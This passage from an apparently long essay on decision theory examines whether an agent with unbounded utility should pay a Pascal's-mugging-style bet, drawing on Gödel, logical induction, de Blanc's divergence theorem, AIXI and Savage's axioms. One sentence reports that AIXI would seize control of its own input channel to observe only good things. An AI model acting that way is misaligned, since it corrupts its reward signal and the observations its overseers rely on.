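The argument is valid, since any finite list of finite numbers has a largest member. It applies to someone who cares only about their own experiences and whose brain cannot grow. But people can also care about differences they would never notice. Nobody can picture the difference between 10^40 happy lives and 10^40 + 1, yet a person can consistently hold that the second is better by one life. A finite brain can write down only finitely many utilities, but it can hold a short rule that assigns infinitely many, such as "one unit for each happy life", just as a child can learn a rule for adding any two whole numbers.

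A limit on the number of possible worlds would be a better reason, because then the rule would apply to only finitely many cases. But Freeman's god can put the universe into infinitely many states. To rely on such a limit, the reader would have to be certain that no such god exists, and someone who is certain of that can refuse the bet even if their utility is unbounded.

Another participant argued that there is a largest number a brain can effectively code. He accepted that a person could want each of an endless series of improvements equally strongly, if there was enough time between them for each new state to become the baseline. He didn't see why anyone would call this unbounded utility. But if all the improvements belong on one scale, n of them are worth n times as much as one, so utility is unbounded. If the scale starts again at each new baseline, no single scale covers the series.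 The person then has preferences but no utility function in the strict sense, which is a different explanation for refusing the bet.

Even where the finite-states argument succeeds, the ceiling may be very high. A brain with 10^15 bits of memory has 2^(10^15) possible states, and each could be worth one unit more than the one before. With this ceiling, Freeman's bet is worth about p × 5 × 10^14 dollars. That is far less than a dollar if p is 10^-30, but more than a dollar if p is above 2 × 10^-15.

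### Too little time to finish

When p is 10^-30, it takes 2 × 10^30 terms to make the bet look worthwhile. A computer that added a billion terms a second would need about 63 trillion years to reach that point, more than 4,000 times the age of the universe. If it only adds terms, it will refuse the bet until then, even though the commenter's proof takes only a few lines.

Other bets have no known shortcut. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that can take either a certain 0.6 or a payoff equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory assumes that the agent knows every mathematical truth relevant to its choice. Its only advice is to calculate the digit and choose accordingly, which would probably take any real agent far too long. According to the paper, an agent that cannot predict the digit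 better than chance should take the 0.6.

Suppose Freeman's god will play only if this digit is 1. A calculation would prove what the digit is, but nobody has time to finish it. An agent that pays only when it has a proof will refuse. An agent that treats the digit like a coin flip will halve its probability of winning each prize but still pay, because half of an infinite expected utility is infinite. So lack of time leads to refusal only if the agent also insists on proof.

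Computer scientists have studied agents that do insist on a proof. FairBot, a program for games in which the players can read each other's code, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that FairBot and its versions with limited resources distinguish only between proving the required statement within their budget and failing to. They treat a statement that is almost certainly true the same as a false one if its proof is a step too long.

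An agent that refuses because a proof would take too long may still be able to prove a great deal in the time it has. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* cites a distinction that the statistician I. J. Good drew in 1971 between perfect or "type I" rationality and "type II" rationality, which concerns how well an agent uses its opportunities to think. A type II chess program runs whichever search leads to the best move, out of those it can finish before its clock runs out. By that standard, the agent's refusal may not be a mistake.

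### An infinite expected utility that the agent cannot prove

More time doesn't always produce a proof. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about systems of axioms for arithmetic whose consequences a program can list. The first shows that if such a system is consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction, it cannot prove some truths about whole numbers. The second shows that if such a system is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency.

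We can build this into a bet. Let C be a program that checks every string of symbols, shortest first, and halts if it finds one that proves a contradiction from the agent's axioms. Freeman's god flips his coin as before. After N tails, he delivers a prize worth DUT × 2^N if C would still be running after N steps, and nothing otherwise.

If the axioms are consistent, C runs forever, the god honors every prize, and the expected utility is infinite. If they are inconsistent, C halts at some step s, and the god honors only the prizes for outcomes with fewer than s tails. The expected utility is then p × s × DUT/2, which is finite. The agent can follow this reasoning, so if it could prove that the bet has infinite expected utility, it could also prove that its axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, it cannot prove this if they are consistent.

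To justify paying the dollar, the agent only needs to know that the bet is worth more than a dollar, not that its expected utility is infinite. If p is 10^-30, it can run C for slightly more than 2 × 10^30 steps. If C is still running after that, the outcomes up to that point are together worth more than a dollar, and the remaining outcomes cannot reduce the total because none of them is a loss. The record of the run is then a proof that the bet is worth more than a dollar. If the price is higher, the agent only needs to run C for longer.

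The agent can even avoid running C. C takes at least one step per string, and there are more than 2 × 10^30 strings of up to 100 bits, so in that many steps it gets no further than strings of about twelve ordinary characters. The agent should be able to show quite quickly, from the usual axioms of arithmetic, that no proof of a contradiction is that short.

The agent relies on being able to approximate the bet's value from below. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard definition: a quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a series of estimates that never decrease and that get as close as required to the true value. A bet's running total is such a series if the agent can calculate the probabilities and prizes and no prize is negative. If the bet is worth more than its price, the total will eventually pass the price,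 and the calculation up to that point proves that the agent should pay. But the agent may never find a proof that a bet is worth less than its price, because a total that has stayed at 99 cents for a long time could still rise.

The method has limits even without losses. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it could be in, with many kinds of non-negative utility function. The paper shows that the value of a course of action can be approximated from below under certain conditions, but notes that this may fail in general. Freeman's game is an easier case because a simple formula gives all its terms.

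The halting problem raises a similar worry about bets. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If we replace C with any other program, we get a bet that has infinite expected utility exactly when that program never halts. So no agent can tell, for every such bet, whether its expected utility is infinite. But an agent can still decide whether to buy any of these bets at a stated price by running the program for the required number of steps. If the program is still running, the agent buys the bet. If it has halted, the agent can calculate the bet's exact value and see that it doesn't justify the price.

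### When the bet includes a possible loss

A possible loss changes this. Suppose again that the agent wins a prize worth DUT × 2^N for N tails if C is still running after N steps. But if C halts at step s, the agent loses DUT × (s + 1) × 2^(s+1) for exactly s tails and gets nothing for more than s. The loss has probability p × (1/2)^(s+1), so it subtracts p × DUT × (s + 1) from the expected utility. The gains from fewer than s tails add only p × DUT × s/2. If C halts at step 10, for instance, the gains add 5 and the loss subtracts 11, in units of p × DUT, so the total is −6.

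If C never halts, there is no loss and the expected utility is infinite. But running C no longer helps the agent, because however long C has run, it might halt at the next step and bring a loss that outweighs all the gains so far. To prove that the bet is worth anything, the agent has to prove that C never halts, and therefore that its own axioms are consistent. It cannot prove this if they are consistent.

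An agent that pays only when it can prove that paying is better will refuse this bet, even though the bet has infinite expected utility. Its utility function can be unbounded and well defined, and it can be as good at proofs as anything that reasons from the same axioms. Every consistent reasoner of this kind is incapable of some proof, so the commenter would not distinguish this agent from the others by calling it "not capable" of the proof it needs.

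Adopting stronger axioms helps only with the current bet. For example, the standard axioms of set theory prove that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but the god can then have C search for contradictions in set theory instead.

Freeman's own offer gives no protection of this kind, because the agent can lose at most a dollar. A mugger would hardly want to add an enormous loss to his offer. But an agent that considers everything a god might do has to consider losses as well as gains.

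Many people are confident that arithmetic is consistent without having derived this from its own axioms. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that its axioms are consistent and is willing to act on this. The bet's gains then add an infinite amount to its expected utility. The expected loss depends on how the agent spreads the other 1% over the steps at which C might halt. If the probability of halting at step s is proportional to 1/s², the expected loss is a sum of terms roughly proportional to s × 1/s² = 1/s. That sum grows without limit, so the expected loss is also infinite and the expected utility is undefined. If the probability instead halves with every step, the expected loss is finite and the agent should take the bet.

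The agent's choice now depends on how quickly its doubts about arithmetic fall off at enormous numbers of steps, and it has hardly any evidence about this. Agents that use a universal prior have a similar problem with much more ordinary choices.

### Giving probabilities to unproved mathematics

Ordinary probability theory gives no guidance on how sure to be of an unproved mathematical statement. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so if the claim is true, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. A perfect reasoner must then be as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

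Their alternative works like a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's current probability for the statement. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard. If there is no efficient way to predict the late digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7.

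A logical inductor also learns to trust its own axioms to a limited extent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's confidence on day n that no contradiction has a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer approaches certainty as n increases. It doesn't have to check all these proofs. For the bet without losses, it can therefore become confident that C will run long enough to justify the price, without waiting for C to do so.

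The bet with a possible loss is harder for a logical inductor. Its probability for a statement that the axioms can neither prove nor refute settles strictly between 0 and 1. The axioms' consistency is such a statement, so the inductor never rules out the loss. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why shares in the inductor's market can't pay out only on proof. Their prices would then track whether a statement is provable, and shares in the axioms' consistency and in their inconsistency would both be worthless if no proof of either ever appeared. A logical inductor's prices for the two instead come to add up to $1.

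In the limit, the inductor assigns zero probability to C halting at any particular step, since the axioms can refute each of these possibilities. But it assigns a positive probability to C halting at *some* step, because the axioms don't rule out interpretations with extra "non-standard" numbers, larger than every ordinary whole number, and C could halt at one of those. So the agent cannot find its expected loss by multiplying each step's loss by its probability and adding up the results. Every term would be zero, even though the inductor assigns a positive probability to a loss.

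Garrabrant and colleagues define expected value, which measures what a bet is worth, only for quantities between 0 and 1. They cut the range into k equal slices, take the probability that the quantity is above the bottom of each slice, and average these probabilities. If k is 4 and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected value is 0.5. They say the definition would be easy to extend to any bounded quantity. It doesn't cover unbounded quantities, so an agent with unbounded utility can't use it to value Freeman's game.

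An obvious repair would be to put a temporary ceiling on the prizes and raise it over time. With a ceiling of 2^K dollars, Freeman's game is worth p × (K/2 + 1) dollars. If p is 10^-30, an agent whose ceiling goes up by a dollar a day will refuse until about day 2^(2 × 10^30), while an agent whose ceiling doubles every day will refuse until about day 2 × 10^30. Both agents have the same values and beliefs, and nothing in the theory favors one schedule over the other.

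An observer could learn very little about a logical inductor from a single refusal. Someone could set all its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day and it would still count as a logical inductor, because the definition concerns only its long-run behavior. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation such a reasoner needs for a given task. A logical inductor also isn't a decision-maker. It doesn't choose what to think about, so it can't concentrate on Freeman's offer when the offer arrives.

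There are limits to what a better theory could provide. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, look for probabilities over the statements of arithmetic that are both coherent and computable. They show that in one well-known framework, where every arithmetical truth has probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, so no program can compute them. If a formula could, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, and the logician Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. When they base the framework on what the axioms can prove instead of on what is true, formulas can define the probabilities but programs still cannot compute them. A logical inductor avoids this problem because its probabilities on any given day are computable but don't have to be fully coherent.

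Oesterheld and colleagues take a more practical approach, in which the agent learns from a long series of decisions. It considers many hypotheses, each of which specifies an action and a predicted reward. If a hypothesis's predicted reward keeps exceeding what the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis, although the tests can become rare. The agent may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

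An agent like this would pay a mugger now and then, receive nothing, and learn to refuse nearly all the time, without needing a proof about the offer. But the theory implies little about an offer that comes only once. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can specify how an agent should best use, for example, ten hours of computing on any problem it might face.

Their theory also limits every reward to between 0 and 1, so no single success can make up for a long record of failures. This limit matters more here than in their own examples. Without it, one success could outweigh any number of lost dollars, and a mugger who claimed to pay out once in 10^30 attempts could explain away every failure the agent lived to see.

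## Why a computable unbounded utility function can leave every action unranked

The bet on the consistency of arithmetic is hard to value because its payments depend on a peculiar program. For some agents, even eating an apple is no easier to value, whether or not anyone has offered them a bet. Peter de Blanc studied agents that give every computable hypothesis a positive probability. He proved that if such an agent has a computable, unbounded utility function, then under one further condition none of its actions has a finite expected utility.

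A universal prior is a starting probability distribution that gives every computable hypothesis a positive probability, usually a higher one if a short program can produce it. In the standard version, which dates to Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964, a program of L bits has a weight of 2^-L. AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable environment, uses a prior of this kind. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as complete because its definition specifies everything, including the prior, which ordinary Bayesian statistics leaves open. But a rule that picks the action with the highest expected reward can't choose between actions if their expected rewards are all infinite or undefined.

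### What the theorem assumes

The simpler version of the theorem comes from de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. It treats the environment as a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent chooses an input, which stands for an action, and the environment returns an output, which stands for what the agent then perceives. The agent has already seen the outputs for finitely many inputs and wants to know the expected utility of a new input, k. The proof needs three assumptions:

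1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits what it has seen.
2. A program can calculate a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities, given the code of the environment.
3. Utility depends only on what the agent perceives, and for any number, a program can find a perception whose utility is at least that far from zero.

The first assumption treats every computable environment as Freeman wanted his readers to treat his offer.

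The second assumption doesn't require the probabilities themselves to be computable, so it can hold for the standard universal prior, whose probabilities are not. Under that prior, the agent can find a lower limit on an environment's probability just by counting the bits in a program that produces it. If the program has 300 bits, the environment has a probability of at least 2^-300. Shorter programs for the same environment can only raise its probability.

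### How the proof works

Suppose all programs are numbered, and let B(x) be the largest output that any program numbered up to x gives for input k, ignoring programs that never halt. B is related to the busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. One version of these numbers is the most steps that a simple Turing machine with a given number of internal states can take before halting. For one to five states, the values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870.

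De Blanc first shows that for any computable function f, B(x) is larger than f(x) for infinitely many values of x. Suppose this were false for some f. Adding a large enough constant to f would then give a computable function F that is always larger than B. By a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, a program can use its own number in the list, so some program, numbered n, prints F(n). Since this program is among those numbered up to n, B(n) must be at least F(n), which contradicts F always being larger than B.

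The next step turns large numbers into large utilities. For each program n, de Blanc describes an environment, E(n). For inputs the agent has tried, E(n) returns the outputs the agent saw, so it fits all the agent's data. For any other input, it runs program n on k and then searches for a perception whose utility is at least as far from zero as the number that program n printed. If program n prints a billion, E(n) produces a gain or loss of at least a billion.

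A program can convert the code of program n into the code of E(n) by following fixed rules, so it can also calculate a lower bound on the probability of E(n). Let q(x) be the largest value of 1 divided by this bound among the environments E(n) with n up to x. Since q is computable, B(x) is larger than q(x) for infinitely many x. For each such x, some environment has a utility with absolute value at least B(x) and a probability of at least 1/q(x), so the product of its probability and utility has absolute value at least 1.

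Expected utility is a sum over environments. Infinitely many of its terms have absolute value at least 1, so the sum does not converge.

The proof depends on programs that can calculate a lower limit on the probability of their own environments. If the limit is 10^-50, the program can print a number larger than 10^50, and the resulting utility makes up for the low probability. A prior that assigns these environments even lower probabilities doesn't avoid the problem as long as a program can still calculate the limit. If the limit falls to 10^-5000, the program prints a larger number.

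For the standard universal prior, a shorter argument gives the same result. Consider the instruction "produce the first universe with utility above n²". Most of the instruction is the same for every n and takes some fixed number of bits, c. Specifying n takes about log2(n) more. The program's weight is therefore about 2^-c/n, and multiplying this by a utility of n² gives 2^-c × n. If c is 1,000, the contribution is above 1 for every n greater than 2^1000. (The program also needs a few bits to mark where n ends, but these don't change the conclusion.)

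### Why this affects every action

Real agents make more than one choice. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considered an agent that alternates forever between acting and perceiving. The agent chooses a policy, a rule for picking each action based on everything that has happened so far. Its utility function assigns a number to each infinite sequence of perceptions.

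A program can read only part of an endless sequence, so the paper replaces the third assumption with one about the sequence's finite beginnings. Utility is "computably unbounded from above" if, for any number, a program can find a finite series of perceptions that guarantees utility above that number, whatever comes afterwards. For example, an agent might care only about how many happy days it has before its first unhappy one, and give utility 0 to a life with no unhappy days. A million happy days followed by an unhappy one then guarantee a utility of a million.

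The results depend on whether utility is unbounded in one direction or both:

| Computably unbounded | Expected utility of every policy |
|---|---|
| from above | plus infinity or undefined |
| from below | minus infinity or undefined |
| from both | undefined |

If utility can never be negative, the expected utility in the first row must be plus infinity, as it is for the agent that counts happy days. If that agent also counted days of suffering as losses, with no limit on their number, every policy would have an undefined expected utility. The 2007 paper calls the expectation "undefined" in all these cases, including those where the sum grows to infinity.

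The problem affects every policy because the environments in the proof produce the same perceptions whatever the agent does. The agent's expected utility sum contains the same infinite collection of large terms whether it pays Freeman, keeps the dollar or eats an apple.

These terms don't cancel when the agent compares two actions. The agent must give a positive probability to environments that deliver enormous utilities only if it pays Freeman, and to others that deliver them only if it doesn't. De Blanc's construction works for each group. If we subtract the utility of keeping the dollar from the utility of paying in each environment, and multiply by the environment's probability, we get infinitely many terms above 1 and infinitely many below −1. The difference between the two actions therefore has no expected value either, even for an agent that only counts happy days.

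More evidence doesn't solve the problem, even if the agent has watched strangers break their promises for a thousand years. Every environment in the proof reproduces the agent's observations exactly, so as those observations rule out other environments, the probabilities of these ones stay the same or rise.

The commenter asked whether a designed AI should send Freeman its money. If the AI's utility function meets de Blanc's condition and it uses a universal prior, maximizing expected utility gives it no reason to pay or to refuse. It could instead check whether one action stochastically dominates the other, but nothing guarantees that either does. If such an AI kept its dollar, that would not be evidence that its utility was bounded or that it was bad at mathematics.

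### An attempted counterexample

A contributor to the forum LessWrong, who found the 2007 proof too difficult to follow all the way through, tried to refute it with an example. He gave his agent a list of possible environments, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Environment i has probability 3/4^i, and these probabilities add up to 1. Whatever the agent does, environment i returns at most 2^i, and the agent's utility is equal to whatever number it receives. Utility is therefore unbounded, but the expected utility is at most

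3/4 × 2 + 3/16 × 4 + 3/64 × 8 + … = 3/2 + 3/4 + 3/8 + … = 3

The arithmetic is correct, but De Blanc's theorem requires the agent to consider every computable environment that fits its data, and another participant showed that the list leaves some out. Suppose the agent has tried some finite set of inputs. Another environment gives the same outputs as the fourth one for those inputs and returns −k for every other input k. The agent cannot tell the two apart from its data, so it has to include both. The contributor accepted that this defeated his example.

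One participant's example shows how much the theorem depends on its first assumption. He said the utility function could be saved if the agent were allowed to give zero probability to hypotheses whose only merit is that nothing has absolutely ruled them out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on October 21, 2011. De Blanc also mentions a smaller set of hypotheses as a possible way out, but it is hard to find a principled reason for excluding some of them other than that they make the sum diverge.

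Another participant thought people easily overstate how widely the theorem applies, because its second assumption is a real restriction. The agent must be able to put a lower limit on an environment's probability without knowing whether the program for it ever produces an output. An agent whose probabilities shrink as fast as utilities grow can violate this assumption and so avoid the theorem's conclusion. But the standard universal prior easily satisfies the assumption, so the theorem applies to the agents de Blanc had in mind.

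### Utility that depends on more than perceptions

De Blanc suspected that the most questionable assumption in his 2009 paper was that utility depends only on perceptions. He compared it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than the people themselves. He noted that his theorem doesn't cover agents that care about the world directly, though he thought the argument might extend to some of them.

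AI designers have a further reason to want such an agent. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a forum post, points out that AIXI would take control of its own input channel if it could, so that it observed only good things. The post proposes a version whose utility function depends on the program that runs the world and on the agent's actions. But it notes that the expected-utility sum might not converge if utility is unbounded, so it assumes bounded utility from then on.

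*The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished set of notes, describes how the sum can fail. Suppose an agent values a universe in proportion to the number of long, happy lives in it. One possible program for the universe contains a record of everything the agent has observed so far. The program reproduces that record, calculates an enormous number from a smaller number m, and then simulates a happy life that many times.

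The fixed part of this program takes C bits. C is huge because it includes all the agent's past observations, but it is the same for every m. Specifying m takes about log2(m) more bits, so the universe has a weight of about 2^(-C)/m. In the notes, the number of lives is m↑↑↑m. When m is 3, this is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below it. Dividing a number this large by m makes almost no difference, so the terms grow without limit.

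The number of lives doesn't need to grow so fast. If the program simulates m happy lives, each value of m contributes about m × (2^-C/m) = 2^-C. As in Freeman's bet, there are infinitely many terms of about the same size. Someone who cares about other people's happiness, not only their own perceptions of it, therefore has the same problem.

The notes divide the program into a workspace, where it calculates the number of lives, and a part that counts as the real universe, an assumption their author admits is potentially weird. Without this division, the calculation itself might create something good or bad, especially if the program has to search for a valuable universe by simulating candidates, some of which might contain great suffering. If the program only has to count lives, the calculation is just arithmetic, and it is hard to see why it would matter much to the total.

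Caring about the world therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. If an agent values happy lives without limit, a programmer who knows this can describe better and better universes. The agent avoids this argument only if its values make such descriptions impossible.

### Utility that no program can calculate

According to de Blanc, an agent with an uncomputable utility function can have unbounded utility while all its policies have finite expected utility. In de Blanc's example, the agent's utility is the Kolmogorov complexity of everything it perceives, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that sequence. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits usually have high complexity. This utility function is uncomputable because no program can calculate the complexity of every sequence.

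He gives no proof, and whether the claim is true depends on the prior. In his paper's example of a prior, he numbers all programs and gives program i a weight of 2^-i. He then leaves out the programs that don't define an environment and scales up the other weights so that they sum to one. His claim is correct for this prior.

The entropy of a distribution is the average of log2(1/p) over its outcomes, where p is the outcome's probability. For the weights 2^-i, this is the sum of i/2^i, which is 2 bits. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that for a computable distribution, the expected complexity of an outcome is at least the entropy and exceeds it by at most a constant. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) gives the same relation for computable distributions with finite entropy. The expected complexity of a program's number is therefore finite under these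 weights.

If the agent's policy is computable, a fixed amount of extra code can produce the agent's perceptions from that number by running the numbered program against the policy. Leaving out some programs and scaling up the weights of the others can multiply the earlier figure by at most a fixed factor, so the expected complexity of the perceptions is also finite.

The standard universal prior gives the opposite result. A 100-bit program is at around number 2^100 in the list, so de Blanc's example gives it a weight of about 2^-(2^100). The standard prior gives it a weight of 2^-100, so long programs and the complex sequences they produce count for much more.

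Complex strings count for so much that expected complexity is infinite. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (Tadaki, 2008) proves this. Here K(s) is the complexity of a finite string s, and each string has a weight of 2^-K(s). These weights are universal, meaning that any distribution a program can approximate from below exceeds them by at most a fixed factor.

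Suppose that the sum of K(s) × 2^-K(s) over all strings were a finite number d. Dividing each term by d would give another distribution that a program could approximate from below. Each string's new weight would be K(s)/d times its universal weight. Since K(s) has no upper limit, this factor would have none either, which contradicts universality. So the sum is infinite, and the universal distribution has infinite entropy.

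Tadaki's strings are finite, while de Blanc's agent perceives an endless sequence. But some of the agent's possible environments show it a finite string, mark where the string ends, and then repeat one symbol forever. Each such sequence is as complex as its string, give or take a constant, and the environment has at least a fixed fraction of the string's weight. So under the standard prior, which is the kind AIXI uses, an agent that values complexity expects infinite utility from every policy, and de Blanc's example fails.

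Expected utility is still infinite if utility grows only as the logarithm of complexity, or the logarithm of that logarithm, because Tadaki's proof also works in these cases. He proves a similar result for the lengths of all programs that halt. An agent that valued worlds by the logarithm of the length of their programs would also have infinite expected utility.

But some uncomputable utility functions do work, even with the standard prior. For any single distribution over an infinite list of outcomes, we can construct an unbounded utility function with a finite expectation. Find a point in the list beyond which the remaining outcomes have a total probability of at most 1/2. Find a later point beyond which the total is at most 1/4, then one for 1/8, and so on. Outcomes before the first point have utility 0, those between the first and second have utility 1, the next group has utility 2, and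 so on without end. The chance of getting a utility of at least k is at most 2^-k, so the expected utility is at most

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

An agent choosing between two policies, such as paying Freeman or not, can place each point far enough down the list to work for both. By de Blanc's theorem, no program can calculate this utility function under a universal prior, or even find outcomes whose utility is guaranteed to grow without limit.

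An agent with this utility function would refuse Freeman's bet. Freeman's god must be able to deliver every prize in the coin game. If a program could do this, the agent would have to give that program a positive probability, and the agent's expected utility would be infinite. We constructed the utility function to have a finite expectation, so no program can deliver every prize. Because the agent considers only computable environments, it gives Freeman's god a probability of zero.

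This agent has a well-defined, unbounded utility function and can be as good at proofs as any other agent, so it is another exception to the three-way claim. It rejects Freeman's premise that his offer has a positive probability. Freeman could reply that nothing the agent has observed rules out an uncomputable god, and that a universal prior just leaves out that possibility.

A more practical objection is that the agent cannot calculate how good most outcomes are, so it would have to choose by guesswork. A designer who wants a working AI has little reason to build one like this.

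### A ceiling on utility

De Blanc thought that bounded utility might be the simplest solution. If every outcome has a utility between −100 and 100, every action's expected utility is also in that range, whatever the prior. The 2007 paper concludes that, under its other assumptions, a computable utility function has finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

AIXI's utility is ordinarily bounded. It adds up rewards from a limited range, and later rewards count for less. If each reward is between 0 and 1, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total cannot exceed 1.

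*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* replaces this sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions. De Blanc's problem does not return, because the paper requires utility to be continuous and the agent has only finitely many actions and possible perceptions at each step. Continuity means that as the agent sees more of any endless history, the highest and lowest utilities still possible both converge to that history's utility.

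Together, these conditions imply that utility is bounded. Suppose it had no upper bound. Only finitely many things can happen at the first step, so at least one of them must leave arbitrarily high utility possible. The same is true at every later step. Following such an outcome at each step gives an endless history along which arbitrarily high utility always remains possible. Continuity rules this out, because the highest utility still possible must approach the finite utility of that history.

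When a program stops producing perceptions, the usual interpretation is that the agent dies. The paper also proposes a cautious alternative, in which the agent doesn't know what comes next and assumes the worst. This wouldn't make unbounded utility workable, because the environments in de Blanc's proof never stop producing perceptions, so their large terms would remain in the sum.

Even bounded utility doesn't guarantee that there is a best policy. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it presses. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and pressing at step 1,000 earns 0.999, so waiting one more step is always better. But an agent that waits forever gets nothing. This utility function is bounded but not continuous, which is why the paper also requires continuity. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* describes a similar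 case and suggests that the agent could settle for a policy that comes within some tiny amount of the upper limit of achievable expected utility. This is possible because every policy has a finite expected utility, so pressing the button at any particular step gives up a definite amount.

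## Arguments that a rational utility function must be bounded

De Blanc favored bounded utility because it gives every action a finite expected utility. Other arguments have a stronger conclusion, that an agent with unbounded utility has inconsistent preferences. If they are sound, the agents in earlier sections that have unbounded utility but refuse Freeman's offer aren't rational, and the three-way claim looks much more plausible.

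### What the standard axioms allow

The best-known reason for thinking that a rational agent has a utility function is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which offer prizes with known probabilities, and it starts from four axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
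2. Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse than B.
4. Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble with some chance of A is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.

If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can give each prize a utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

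The usual form of the theorem covers lotteries with finitely many prizes and allows unbounded utility. An agent that assigns utility n to n happy days satisfies all four axioms, since every lottery with finitely many prizes has a finite expected utility. But Freeman's game has infinitely many prizes, so this form of the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Suppose the agent also ranks countable mixtures by expected utility. These are lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes, whose probabilities sum to one. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, there is a prize worth at least 2, another worth at least 4, another worth at least 8, and so on. Let L be the lottery that gives the nth of these prizes with probability 2^-n. As in the St. Petersburg game, each prize adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so L's expected utility is infinite.

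Ranking L by its expected utility violates continuity. L is better than the first prize, which is better than a prize worth 0, so continuity requires that some gamble between L and the prize worth 0 be worse than the first prize. But even a 10^-100 chance of L has infinite expected utility, which makes every such gamble better than the first prize. An agent that ranks all these lotteries by expected utility and satisfies the axioms must therefore have bounded utility.

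An argument for a bound doesn't have to assume that the agent ranks infinite lotteries by expected utility. A participant in a forum discussion of the theorem proposed a weaker assumption that also leads to a bound: if every prize in a lottery is at least as good as some outcome, then so is the lottery. If the four axioms hold for all countable mixtures, L must have some finite utility. If that utility were 50, the first 51 prizes would still contribute at least 51, and the rest couldn't reduce the total because they are all better than a prize worth 0. Any other finite utility leads to the same contradiction.

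Another participant saw no need to assign a utility to the St. Petersburg game. He thought requiring a complete ranking of such games was no more reasonable than requiring every infinite sequence of numbers to converge. On this view, completeness is the axiom to give up, and only for some infinite lotteries.

### Savage's seventh axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences between acts. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. For example, leaving an umbrella at home means getting wet if it rains and having free hands if it doesn't.

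Savage's first axiom, P1, requires a complete and transitive ranking of all acts. P2, the sure-thing principle, requires the choice between two acts to depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. Under P3, a better outcome stays better whatever event it depends on. Under P4, the size of the prize doesn't affect which event an agent would rather bet on. P5 excludes agents that are indifferent to everything. P6 requires that we can divide the possible states so finely that changing an act within any one part doesn't reverse a strict preference.

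These six axioms give the agent probabilities and utilities that correctly rank acts with finitely many outcomes. P7 extends the ranking to other acts. It implies that one act is at least as good as another if it is at least as good as every outcome the other could produce. This sounds harmless, since nobody should prefer a sealed box to a car that is at least as good as anything the box might contain.

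Savage didn't realize at first that his axioms require utility to be bounded. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, credits the discovery to Peter Fishburn and Savage himself, and notes that Kenneth Arrow found the same result for a similar set of axioms.

The argument for an upper limit on utility compares two acts. Suppose that there is no such limit, and divide the possible states into events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Act f produces an outcome worth at least 2^n in the nth event. Replacing every outcome after the nth event with one worth 0 would not improve f, but the resulting act would still have an expected utility of at least n. Since n can be as large as we like, f is better than any single outcome.

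Act g is the same as f, except that it produces an outcome worth 0 in the first event. P2 and P3 imply that f is better than g. But g is also better than any single outcome, for the same reason as f, so it is better than every outcome f could produce. P7 then implies that g is at least as good as f, which contradicts f being better than g. A similar pair of acts shows that utility must also have a lower limit.

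Someone who wants to keep unbounded utility could drop P7. But then nothing guarantees that the agent's utilities predict its preferences between acts with infinitely many outcomes. Dropping P7 would also weaken Freeman's argument, because it uses the expected utility of such an act to conclude that the reader should pay.

### Leaving some lotteries unranked

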